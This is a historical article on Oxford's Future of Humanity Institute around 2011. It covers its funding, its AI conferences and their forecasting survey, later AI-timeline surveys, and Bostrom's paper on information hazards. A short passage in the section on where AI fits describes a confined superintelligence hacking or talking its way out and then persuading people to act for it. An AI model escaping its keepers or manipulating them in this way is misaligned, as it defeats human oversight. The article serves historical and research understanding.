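# The Future of Humanity Institute in 2011

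## What the Future of Humanity Institute was before 2011

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a small research group at Oxford University that studied humanity's long-term future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. In 2011 FHI held its first conference centred on artificial intelligence and won a second large grant from the Oxford school that had paid for its start. Bostrom also published a paper that year on the harms that true information can do. FHI later became one of the first academic centres for research on the dangers of advanced AI, and that work began to displace Bostrom's original subjects around 2011.

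Most of the detail about the early years comes from Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist who joined in January 2006 and stayed to the end. He wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), which he calls an epitaph and an oral history, and he warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. He wrote it knowing that AI had become the institute's best-known subject, so he may have made FHI's path to AI look neater than it was. Parts of his account can be checked against documents from the time, including FHI's first web page, a job advertisement and passages from its annual reports.

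### A three-year project

The money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future. In June 2005 he endowed a new interdisciplinary research school at Oxford, the James Martin 21st Century School, renamed the Oxford Martin School in 2010. Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005) put the gift at £60 million. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), by the journalist Tom Ough, puts it at more than £70 million, then the largest benefaction in the university's history. FHI got a small part of this, enough to employ a few people for three years.

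Bostrom was then a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in improving human abilities, told him that Martin planned to fund research on the future, and Bostrom took his case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, Bostrom also sat next to Martin at a dinner and won him over by talking about the end of the world. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point, and he no longer remembers which dinner was which.

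Without a patron like Martin, the institute would probably not have existed. Sandberg points out that academic funders like subjects with prestige, a track record and a clear home in one discipline, and FHI had none of these. Martin thought the 21st century would make or break civilisation, and he spoke up for the institute when he visited Oxford.

The Future of Humanity Institute said on its first web page that it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". It listed four research programmes. Two were about human enhancement, the use of science and technology to improve people's abilities, moods or lifespans. One of these would study how to do it, and the other would study how people judge it and whether their judgements are sound. The third programme would study global catastrophic risks. The fourth covered the impact of future technologies, and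 AI appeared there once, alongside molecular manufacturing (building things with atomic precision), as an example of a radical technology.

Bostrom worried most about what he had called existential risks in a 2002 paper. These are risks of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If a tyranny took over the world and nobody could ever overthrow it, that would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would survive but lose most of what it might have become. A war that killed a billion people would not be one if civilisation later recovered. FHI used a looser term, "global catastrophic risk", for anything that might do serious harm to human well-being across the world.

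Bostrom had also argued for putting existential risks first in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". A civilisation that spread through space could support an enormous number of good lives, so each year of delay loses a great deal of value. But that loss is a tiny fraction of what extinction would destroy. Anyone who adds up value across all possible lives should therefore care far more about reaching that future safely than about reaching it quickly. Bostrom aimed the argument at utilitarians and people with similar views, and it has much less force for those who do not count possible future people in this way.

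### Four salaries and a European grant

For its first few years, FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director: Sandberg, Rebecca Roache and Rafaela Hillerbrand. Roache joined in 2006 to work on the ethics of enhancement and new technology. Hillerbrand arrived in December 2006, according to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, to study decisions under risk and uncertainty. They worked in Littlegate House, an office block that FHI shared with other small university groups. They didn't have to teach, but their jobs weren't permanent.

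In September 2009, FHI advertised a two-year fellowship on a salary scale from £28,839 to £38,757. The blog Moral Machines reposted the advertisement as *PostDoc with Nick Bostrom at Oxford* (2009). The successful candidate would pursue independent research, assist Bostrom with his, and help the Faculty of Philosophy with examining and administration. The advertisement listed FHI's work areas as catastrophic risks, probability and rationality, the impacts of future technologies, and the ethics of enhancement, but did not mention AI.

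Sandberg defends the short contracts as the only way to take a chance on an unusual candidate, because the university made it practically impossible to dismiss anyone. He guesses that about 30% of the people the institute hired over its whole existence received an offer to stay after their first contract.

The drawback was that the staff could shrink to almost nothing. In September 2011 the writer Kaj Sotala compared FHI's output with that of the Singularity Institute, an American charity that worked on AI risk. His *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (Sotala, 2011) quotes FHI's explanation of its record for those years. Roache had been on maternity leave for a year. The newest fellow, Eric Mandelbaum, whom FHI had picked from more than 170 applicants, had been in the job for two months. For half of the two-year period, Bostrom and Sandberg had been the only research staff.

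With so little money, FHI took on work that others would pay for. Its first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008 to examine the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. FHI and the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics carried out Oxford's share, which covered cognitive enhancement (improving memory, attention or reasoning). Sandberg recalls that the staff would produce the required "deliverables" and use the freedom the grant gave them to pursue the questions they actually cared about.

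This was serious work. One paper from the period, by Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, introduced the "reversal test" for people who object that raising human intelligence would be bad overall. If they think lowering it would also be bad, they believe that intelligence happens to be at the best possible level, and they owe some reason for thinking so. Without one, the likelier explanation is a bias towards the status quo. A survey of cognitive enhancement by Bostrom and Sandberg was also widely read. When Sotala counted citations to the 22 journal articles that FHI had highlighted for 2008 to 2010, the survey had 39 of the 59, though it had been available for longer, since Bostrom had posted a draft in 2006.

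FHI's members still thought they were spreading themselves too thin. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters, which was a lot for an institute paying four salaries. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this work may have done more to satisfy grants than to advance the institute's mission. In an online discussion in June 2011, Bostrom blamed the "dispersion" on a lack of unrestricted funds. "We have to chase academic funding pots," he wrote, and this forced the staff to do work less relevant to the problems they would rather have tackled. He added that it would be unfortunate if private donors then held that work against the institute.

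Bostrom was making a case for donations, and his explanation is probably only part of the truth. It fits the ENHANCE years better than 2008-09. By then, about half the budget came from Martin's school and about half from a few philanthropists, according to a passage from the annual report that a reader posted under Sotala's article. The donations came to roughly £231,000, of which one unnamed donor had given £161,308. This funding was fragile, but relying on it wasn't quite the same as depending on research grants.

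Hiring also made the work less focused. Members of the wider faculty sat on the appointment panels, and Sandberg says that some hires had to be people whose output ordinary academics would recognise. Carl Shulman, who later wrote several papers with Bostrom, estimated in the 2011 discussion that a two-year postdoc cost about $200,000 and that FHI got one researcher like Sandberg or Ord from every two or three hires. With more unrestricted money, FHI could have hired more people, but some of them would not have been researchers of that kind either.

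### Brain emulation and catastrophic risks

FHI's work that led towards AI developed over the same period. One strand was whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain so that it behaves as the brain does. Researchers would scan a brain finely enough to capture the structures that matter, software would turn the scans into a model of the cells and their connections, and a powerful enough computer would run the model. FHI held a workshop on the idea on 26 and 27 May 2007, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published the result as *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, a 130-page report on the technical advances that emulation would need.

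Emulation appeals to people thinking about the future of machine intelligence because, if the copy is accurate at a low enough level, nobody has to understand how the brain produces thought. The question of when machines will think becomes a set of narrower questions about microscopes, image processing and computing power, which people can at least begin to estimate. Emulation also connected FHI's older interests with its later ones, since an emulated person would be both a human mind and software. Sandberg recalls that AI first interested the institute mostly as a possible amplifier of human capability, and that the risks became prominent soon afterwards. The roadmap drew little attention at first, and Sotala found 15 citations to it by September 2011.

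Another strand was catastrophic risk, and here FHI had to work out methods as well as look at particular dangers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg took up the fear that particle accelerators might create something able to destroy the planet. Physicists had calculated that the chance was minuscule. The trouble is that the calculation might be wrong, so the true chance of disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound calculation) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed calculation) × P(flawed)

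In an invented example, a calculation gives a risk of one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and where there is a mistake the risk is one in ten thousand. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the published figure. Readers can therefore learn little from a very small risk figure in a safety report unless the chance of an error behind it is also very small. The three argued that the earlier safety analyses had a flaw and suggested how to make later ones more watertight, but they did not conclude that accelerators were dangerous.

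FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008, according to the conference website. That year Oxford University Press also published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, with chapters on dangers such as asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism and advanced nanotechnology. Sandberg considers the conference a milestone because no academic field was yet devoted to threats of this size, and it brought together people who might form one. AI was one of several topics, and the speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist at the Singularity Institute. Bostrom had known him since the 1990s through a mailing list for people who hoped to use technology to transcend human limits. Yudkowsky had also been writing since 2006 for *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog on rationality that FHI had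 helped to start.

### The chapter that outgrew its book

By about 2010 the enhancement work was winding down. Sandberg gives two reasons. Enhancement looked unlikely to change much in the coming years, while catastrophic risks and AI looked more urgent and more important. The academic debate had also settled, without consensus but with everyone in a fairly fixed position, so another paper would add little. Sandberg does not list funding as a reason, but the European money had run out in 2008, and that almost certainly mattered too. The change was gradual. Two of the three events that FHI listed in its achievement report for 2008 to 2010 were about cognitive enhancement, and the third was about governing a turbulent world.

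In a paper he wrote in 1997, Bostrom estimated that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. Members of FHI had talked about the dangers of AI for years, but they had not made it a central part of their academic research. "Utility Indifference", a technical report by the mathematician Stuart Armstrong that FHI issued in 2010, was a rare exception. It discussed how to design an AI that is indifferent to certain facts and has no motive to interfere with them.

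In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general, with one chapter on AI. According to Sandberg, that chapter soon got out of hand. It was about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, and above all the possibility that an AI might get there by improving itself. An AI that can improve its own design may become better at making each further improvement, perhaps quickly. This was harder to fit in a chapter than a risk like asteroids, where the main questions are how big they are, how often they strike and what it would take to deflect one. The academic literature had barely touched the questions about superintelligence, which included how soon it might come and by what route, what it would want, and whether anyone could control something so much cleverer than themselves.

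The chapter turned into a research project and then into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014. Ough and Sandberg disagree about when this started. Ough says Bostrom began the book on catastrophic risks in the early 2010s, as interest in AI revived. Sandberg's date of 2009 is more believable, since people at the institute's conference in January 2011 were already reading an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*.

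## The Winter Intelligence Conference of January 2011 and its survey

The people reading that manuscript had come to Oxford for the Winter Intelligence Conference, which FHI held at St Catherine's College and Jesus College from 14 to 17 January 2011. Sandberg calls it FHI's first conference explicitly focused on AI, but machines were only part of the programme. *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011*, a short notice by FHI, describes a long weekend for experts and students of philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence. The questions were what holds our experiences together, what forms intelligence can take, and how to create effective collective or artificial intelligence. About 85 people seem to have attended, judging by the response rate of the survey FHI took on the third day.

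### Talks on groups, minds and machines

The written record of the talks is thin. FHI put recordings online, but its conference report gives most speakers about a sentence each. The Oxford Martin School's spring *Newsletter* (2011) describes the whole event in half a line, as "an interdisciplinary conference on new kinds of intelligence".

Some of the talks had little to do with computers. The philosopher Bryce Huebner argued that a group of people is intelligent only if it has the right internal structure. The economist Garett Jones discussed the paradox that higher cognitive ability seems to help a person's society more than it helps the person, possibly because intelligence makes cooperation easier. If society does gain more, people deciding whether to enhance their own minds would leave out most of the benefit, which is relevant to the enhancement work that FHI was then winding down.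 The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber spoke about what theoretical computer science might contribute to ideas about intelligence, creativity and consciousness.

In the session on machine intelligence, Matthew Blaschko and Ben Kuipers described the state of the art in machine perception and learning. Participants then discussed how having a body helps or limits the development of advanced AI. Moshe Looks, from Google, said that the enormous data sets coming from the internet, smart objects and people's own recordings might lead to a statistical kind of "intelligence" very unlike the traditional picture of AI. Of all the talks, this one comes closest to what happened later, since today's large language models learn from huge collections of text.

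Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed the foresight needed to reach safe and beneficial AI. A reader of LessWrong, a forum on rationality, recalled that Yudkowsky presented *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011). The paper also appeared that August at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with broad abilities like a person's. Yudkowsky claimed that an AI pursuing a simple goal would not create a future that people would find worth having.

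Boredom was one of the examples. People tire of repeating even very good experiences, and they value variety for its own sake. A machine that explored only as a means to some other end would stop once it found the best option and repeat it forever. One reader objected that such a machine would have a huge amount to explore, since expanding through the galaxy would take so long. That would only delay the repetition. Another critic complained that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man, because nobody serious still thought simple goals were enough.

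Demis Hassabis also spoke, representing DeepMind, a newly founded AI company. Written accounts of the conference do not cover his argument. He spoke again at the AGI conference in August. According to the *Report on the Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, he stressed there that the field had no strong theory of how sensing and movement connect with abstract thought, and he suggested looking to neuroscience for ideas, such as how the cortex and hippocampus interact. He may well have made a similar case in Oxford.

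The draft of *Superintelligence* that FHI had circulated may have influenced the survey's results, because some respondents had probably just read or heard Bostrom's reasons for thinking that advanced AI could end in catastrophe.

### Thirty-five replies

Participants completed the survey anonymously on paper on 16 January. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, report that 35 people returned the form, a response rate of about 41%. Sandberg and Bostrom defined a human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as one that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including tasks that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. They asked participants by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress.

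| Chance of HLMI | Earliest answer | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

Respondents could also write "never". Two of the 35 implied that HLMI was impossible, and three more implied that the chance of its ever arriving was between 50% and 90%. The dates in the table appear to leave out these five people, which makes the group look a little more confident than it was, especially in the 90% row. The table gives the first quartile for the 10% date correctly as 2020. *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* (2014), a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, gives it as 2015, which was the earliest answer anyone gave.

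The answers varied widely around the medians. The middle half of the dates given for a 50% chance spans 40 years, and for a 90% chance it spans 150. Sandberg was annoyed that the graphs made so little use of this spread. On his blog, where he posted as Anders3 (2011), he fitted a probability curve to each person's three dates and combined the curves into one group forecast. After he ruled out dates in the past, this forecast gave a 10% chance before 2020, 50% before 2059 and 90% before 2173.

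The combined 50% date is later than the median of 2050 because the median doesn't depend on how late the latest answers are. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 60%, 50% and 10%. The median 50% date is 2050, but the average chance by then is 40%, so the average reaches 50% later.

Before Sandberg ruled out past dates, his curves implied a 9.5% chance that human-level AI already existed. This came from how widely spread some answers were, not from a mistake in the fitting. In his example, a triangular curve that gives 10% by 2020 and 50% by 2200 has to start in 1957. He concluded that people picture the probability dropping quickly to zero outside the range they name, which he thought was overconfident given how little anyone knows about the subject.

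Participants agreed even less on the other questions. They thought industry, academia and the military or government were most likely to build the first HLMI, with no statistically significant difference between the three, and that small groups and open-source projects were less likely to. A few wrote in their own candidates, including the finance industry and an accident in a project on narrow AI. Thirty-two participants answered a question about how closely HLMI would resemble the human brain. Eight expected something extremely close to biology, such as whole brain emulation, 12 expected a design substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected a completely artificial one. With so few answers, this result is indistinguishable from an even split.

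Participants also divided their probability between five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". Most of the probability went to the two extremes. Sandberg and Bostrom found that many individuals gave high probabilities to both, so the result did not simply reflect a split between optimists and pessimists. These participants expected the stakes to be very high but did not know which way things would go. Bostrom held a similar view, and he had organised the meeting and shared his draft, so it is hard to tell how many people already held this view when they arrived.

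The survey also asked participants how likely IBM's computer Watson was to beat two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in mid-February, a few weeks later. Their median answer was 64.5%, with answers from 30% to 90%, and Watson won. Philosophers were the most doubtful, with a median of 50%, and the group from general academia and business was the most confident, at 70%. These differences were not significant either. A single quiz isn't enough to judge how good the participants' probabilities were, but their answers suggest that even this audience was not especially optimistic about the AI of its day.

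### A small and interested sample

Sandberg and Bostrom said the results should be taken with "a large grain of salt" because the form was simple, the sample was small, and some people had come in groups that presumably shared opinions. When he announced the findings in *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), Sandberg added that they did not prove anything in particular.

Selection bias is a bigger problem than sample size. People who think AI will soon change the world are more likely to spend a weekend discussing it, so AI Impacts argue that the respondents probably expected AI sooner than other experts of similar standing. The broad programme may have reduced this bias, since some people came to discuss collective intelligence or consciousness. But about 50 attendees did not return the form, and those who did were unusually keen. They averaged 3.75 out of five when asked how much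 they had previously thought about these issues, which is close to having a minor research focus on them.

An older poll suggests how much the answers can depend on who is asked. In 2006, the organisers of a conference marking 50 years of AI research asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Müller and Bostrom obtained these previously unpublished figures from the organisers and reported them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The question described a harder task for machines than the Oxford one did, but that is unlikely to fully explain why 41% said never in 2006, compared with two of 35 people in Oxford.

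In a LessWrong discussion headed *Machine Intelligence Survey*, one reader compared the survey to asking the Montgolfier brothers, the balloon pioneers, when someone would land on the moon. Their expertise in what people had done so far told them little about what a moon landing would need. Another reader accused FHI of using doom to raise money and of surveying its "friends and associates". The reader offered no evidence about motive, but the complaint about the sample was fair, and Sandberg and Bostrom had more or less conceded it.

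The survey found no significant differences between philosophers, AI researchers, other computer scientists and everyone else on who would build HLMI, what it would be like or how it would turn out. This is weak evidence that the groups agreed, because with 6 philosophers, 8 people from AI and robotics and 8 from computer science and engineering, the survey could have detected only very large differences. It can show that a mixed group of interested academics took the possibility of HLMI by mid-century seriously, and that many of them had both great hopes and great fears about it, but it is almost no help in estimating when HLMI would arrive.

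### Other groups, other dates

Two years earlier, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel had surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, asking about three achievements instead of one. The median date for a 50% chance was 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that people cannot tell from a human's) and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel prize. The dates for a 90% chance ranged from 2075 to 2100. The Oxford group gave later dates, mainly for a 90% chance, where its median was 2150.

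AGI conferences attract people who are trying to build AGI or hope to, so their participants can be expected to give earlier dates. At AGI-11 in August 2011, nearly half of 60 participants expected AGI before 2030, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*. Nobody in Oxford had given a 50% date earlier than 2030. A 2005 survey of 26 contributors to a book on converging technologies, listed in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, had a later median of 2085.

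Müller and Bostrom tried to improve on the 2011 survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to about 550 people in four groups and got 170 replies, or 31%. The median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%, all earlier than in the 2011 survey. This doesn't show that opinion had moved, because the later survey set an easier standard. It kept the abbreviation HLMI but used it for "high-level machine intelligence", which could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", while the 2011 standard was replacing people in virtually all cognitive tasks.

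The mix of respondents had also changed. The largest group, with 72 of the 170 replies, came from the AGI conference and its companion meeting in Oxford in December 2012. This group's median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040. The median for the 29 who replied from among the 100 most-cited AI authors was 2050, the same as the 2011 figure. The two groups differed even more over brain emulation, which 46% of the AGI group and none of the most-cited authors picked as one of the approaches likely to contribute most to HLMI.

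Expectations of extreme outcomes also varied by group. The AGI group gave an average probability of 28% to an extremely good outcome and 24% to an extremely bad one. The most-cited authors gave 20% and 8%, and put their largest share, 40%, on an outcome that was good on balance. The 2011 respondents' view of the stakes was evidently not common among senior AI researchers.

### The forecasts in late 2026

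Sandberg and Bostrom also asked participants for a milestone that, once reached, would make them expect HLMI within five years. They list 24 answers, two of which amount to "no". Ten mention emulating a brain or matching an animal, such as a mouse, a rat, a dog, a crow or an ape. Others proposed a machine at the level of a toddler, a win in an Oxford Union-style debate, or a world-beating chess program written by another AI. One participant thought the milestone had already been passed, because otherwise nobody would have funded such a discussion.

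One respondent named AI mathematicians that match the best human ones, and as of late 2026 AI has made substantial progress towards this. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040.

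But even an AI that equalled the best mathematicians might not be within five years of HLMI. A machine can practise mathematics and learn from reliable corrections because a computer can check its proofs. The 2011 definition also requires common sense and social skills, which are much harder to check.

Another respondent chose "a human level AI researcher". AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, but it does not yet do the whole job. This milestone is a more reliable sign of approaching HLMI than mathematics is, though partly because it is so close to HLMI itself. A machine that could do everything a human AI researcher does would already have much of the scientific creativity in the definition of HLMI, and it could work on whatever was missing.

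The animal milestones have held up worst. Many respondents pictured AI progressing from the level of a rat to that of an ape and then a human, or through the copying of larger and larger brains, but the systems that now do advanced mathematics were not developed in either way.

The year 2050 is still a popular date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median year for a similar milestone was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events. The milestone was AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is stricter in one way than the 2011 Oxford definition, which required only that machines could substitute for people. It also covers occupations, whereas the Oxford definition covered virtually all cognitive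 tasks.

The two surveys also made different assumptions. The 2011 participants assumed only that no global catastrophe would interfere. The 2026 forecasters assumed that the milestone would come this century, which the median superforecaster considered 80% likely. The superforecasters' 50% date under that assumption was 2047. Without it, they saw roughly a 40% chance by 2047 (half of 80%), so their 50% date would be later.

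The shared date of 2050 does little to vindicate anyone. Müller and Bostrom had noted that predictions about AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. The year 2050 was 39 years away in 2011 and 24 years away in 2026.

### The conference of December 2012

FHI held its second Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford in December 2012, this time mainly on AI. It hosted AGI-12, that year's conference on artificial general intelligence, followed by its own meeting on the impacts and risks of AGI. Omohundro (2012), in *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, calls FHI's own meeting the first conference on that subject. Steve Omohundro's talk began with technologies that would soon make some of their own decisions, such as self-driving cars, military drones and rapid financial trading.

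Of the 111 people at the two meetings, only seven came just for the one on impacts, so most of the potential audience for talks on risk wanted to build AGI. Bostrom spoke about how to control a system that can improve itself, according to *The SuperIntelligence Control Problem* (2013), a summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which he co-founded. The philosopher Aaron Sloman asked how a planet could produce minds, mathematics and music. IEET's *Metamorphogenesis* (2013) dates that talk to 10 December.

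The other recordings listed in *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available* include talks by Stuart Armstrong on the poor record of AI predictions and Miles Brundage on the limits of machine ethics. Sandberg discussed the ethics of brain emulations, and Carl Shulman asked whether people could use untrustworthy emulations to make trustworthy ones. FHI expected to hold the conference every two years but planned none for the following winter because it was busy starting new projects. In September 2013, it hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the keynote.

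## Bostrom's paper on information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), published in the *Review of Contemporary Philosophy*, sets out the ways in which true information can do harm. Much of the paper had been written by December 2009, when a draft (Bostrom, 2009) with nearly the same opening sections was already online. The draft began with a line from Ecclesiastes, "he that increaseth knowledge increaseth sorrow", which Bostrom dropped from the journal version.

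An information hazard is a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom left out false information, such as a mistaken report that a drug is safe, because many of the ways it hurts people are obvious. He also left out orders, such as a dictator's command to invade, because the harm they do doesn't come from informing anyone.

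Bostrom set out to catalogue the harms that knowledge can cause. He did not estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, and he said that anyone drawing conclusions about policy would have to do both. The catalogue is therefore not evidence that knowledge is harmful on balance. Bostrom thought that people might be investing too little in finding and sharing information, even after counting all the hazards.

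### Two ways of sorting the harms

Bostrom sorts information hazards by how the information reaches people and by the harm it does, so the same leak can have two labels. If spies copy a weapon's blueprint, the leak is a data hazard because of the form the information takes, and also an enemy hazard because an enemy gains from it.

Bostrom distinguishes six modes of information transfer. A blueprint for a nuclear weapon is a data hazard. The bare idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission is an idea hazard, because a capable team might work out the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. An enemy has to find the effective ways to do harm among countless possibilities, and a public debate about a country's worst weaknesses can shorten the search. Clumsy censorship can also draw attention to what it tries to suppress. His example is *Spycatcher*,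 a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

The other modes are easier to overlook. A template hazard can come, for example, from a bad role model whom people copy without noticing. An evocation hazard comes from how someone presents information, since a vivid description can stir up feelings that a dry one would not. A signalling hazard comes from what an action reveals about the person doing it. Bostrom's example is a serious academic who avoids a subject because it attracts cranks. The subject then loses its ablest researchers, or those who stay add needless formalism that cranks can't imitate. He was probably thinking of his own field, where FHI had struggled to find academic funders.

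The classification by effect has six groups:

| Group | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|
| Adversarial risks | An enemy copies a country's new weapons and uses them against it |
| Risks to social organisation and markets | Buyers suspect that sellers are hiding faults and offer low prices, so owners of good used cars don't sell |
| Risks of irrationality and error | People who see a high number on a wheel of fortune guess that Africa has more countries |
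| Risks to valuable states and activities | Bostrom's grandfather gives away the result of a football match that his father had planned to watch later |
| Risks from information technology systems | A government database works as intended, and a later government uses it to persecute people |
| Risks from development | Basic research in physics leads to nuclear weapons |

With a range from spoiled football matches to nuclear war, calling something an information hazard tells nobody how much to worry about it.

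### The drivers who were better off in fog

Some of these harms can occur without an enemy or faulty reasoning. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines hundreds of rock fans driving to the Glastonbury festival who reach a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each driver vaguely remembers the way, with a 2/3 chance of being right, and can see which way the cars in front turned.

Suppose the first two drivers both follow their own memories. The chance that both are right is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the chance that both are wrong is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they turn different ways. If the third driver sees them turn the same way, the chance that they are wrong is

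(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

If the third driver remembers the road going the other way, the chance that the first two cars are wrong rises to 1/3. That is still less than a half, so it makes sense to follow them. The fourth driver and everyone behind can reason in the same way, so nobody's memory matters after the second car. There is a 1/9 chance that every car gets lost and the organisers cancel the festival.

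In thick fog, nobody can see the car in front, so everyone has to rely on memory. About two thirds of the fans arrive, and the festival starts. The others can then hear the music and find their way. The group does better even though each driver has less information.

This result depends on the music. Without it, fog would leave a third of the drivers lost. In clear weather, a driver far back in the queue will almost certainly be following an earlier pair that agreed (if the first two cars disagree, they cancel out and the next pair starts afresh). Such a pair is right four times in five, so this driver does better than in fog. Fog helps only because the festival needs some people to arrive, and they can then guide the rest.

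### When a military leader should slow down

A country's military research can end up arming its enemies, through spies, leaks or observation. One answer is to keep inventing faster than rivals can copy. Bostrom argues that a country with a very large lead may be safer if it slows down, even if the new weapons would help it at least as much as its enemies, and even if it could easily afford the research.

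Bostrom supposes that nobody can keep weapons secret for more than about one generation of technology. In an invented example, a leader in weapons technology that introduces a new generation every ten years stays one generation ahead. If it introduces one every five years, its lead is still only one generation, but after 30 years its weapons have advanced by six generations instead of three. Its rivals' weapons have advanced almost as far, so a war could be much more destructive.

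A type of weapon may also have a limit to how effective it can become. Bostrom suggests that the hydrogen bomb is close to the limit for deterrence. Once the leader reaches the limit, its rivals can catch up, so it should advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

This is good advice only for a leader that knows how far ahead it is, because a leader that overestimates its rivals will see no reason to slow down, and one that underestimates them may lose its lead. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler might get the bomb first. Bostrom calls that fear reasonable, though it turned out to be unfounded. The physicist Richard Feynman later thought he had been right to join but wrong not to reconsider once it was clear that Germany had failed.

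### Where AI fits

Bostrom's summary table lists "artificial intelligence hazard" under information technology systems, along with failures and misuse of information infrastructure. He defines it as a risk that comes mainly from a program's cognitive abilities, whatever machinery it controls at first. A superintelligence that could only exchange text with its keepers might hack or talk its way out, and then take control of robots or persuade people to act for it.

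In the text, though, Bostrom mostly excludes AI from the category of information system hazards. A virus that infected an AI's operating system would count as one, but a danger arising from the AI's own goals and abilities would not. He points out that the human brain is also an information system in a sense, and he thinks a category covering every danger from intelligence would be too mixed to be useful.

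Bostrom discusses AI again as a development hazard, in which progress in a field of knowledge creates capabilities with bad consequences, regardless of who the current rivals are. Here the hazardous information is the research that lets people build the AI. Much of it may not look like AI research, since Bostrom expects AI developers to draw on neuroscience, probability theory and semiconductor physics. Hardly anyone would want to restrict all of those fields, so the category helps explain where the danger comes from but is little use for deciding what to withhold.

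Readers who know only Bostrom's table will miss his exclusion. Ruben Bloom and Alex_Altair's entry *Information Hazards*, on a forum for AI safety research, reproduces the table and the definition of an AI hazard but leaves out the exclusion.

### Restraint or openness

Bostrom thinks many information hazards need no response and others have mild remedies. For example, people who hate spoilers can avoid reviews, and when partial information causes the problem, releasing more may solve it.

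Bostrom describes two responses to the question of how to treat research in general and does not choose between them. One is selective restraint, in which society would promote some areas of knowledge, leave others alone and perhaps impede a few. Scholars are biased in favour of their own fields, so outsiders would help to decide, and democratic processes might have more influence over research. The other is a firm commitment to open inquiry. Its supporters can admit that some truths are harmful, but they think people are better off on balance without controls, which bring dangers of their own.

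Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on those dangers. Kantrowitz was not surprised that people with access to secrets see publication as a threat to national security, because the secrets give them status and power. This is a good reason to be suspicious of their view, though they could still be right about the threat. Kantrowitz also argued that a country that chose openness on its own, at least in peacetime, would be militarily stronger. That is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's example of a leader whose inventions leak to its enemies, and Bostrom does not say which effect is larger.

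Bostrom adds that the best reason for uncompromising openness may itself be an information hazard. Some norms survive only because people expect each other to follow them, and he calls information that weakens those expectations a norm hazard. If scholars suppress the truth whenever it seems convenient, others may learn to expect this and do the same. Someone could therefore accept everything he writes about harmful truths and still refuse to suppress any of them.

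### Who should decide to publish

Bostrom said in a footnote that he hoped to discuss policy in a companion paper, but it is not clear that he ever wrote one. The nearest thing is a paper about who should make decisions such as whether to publish a discovery. FHI first issued it as a working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013). The published version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg 2016), considers a group of people who can each take such a step alone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each may misjudge what that is. The discovery comes out if even one of them decides to publish it, so the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic.

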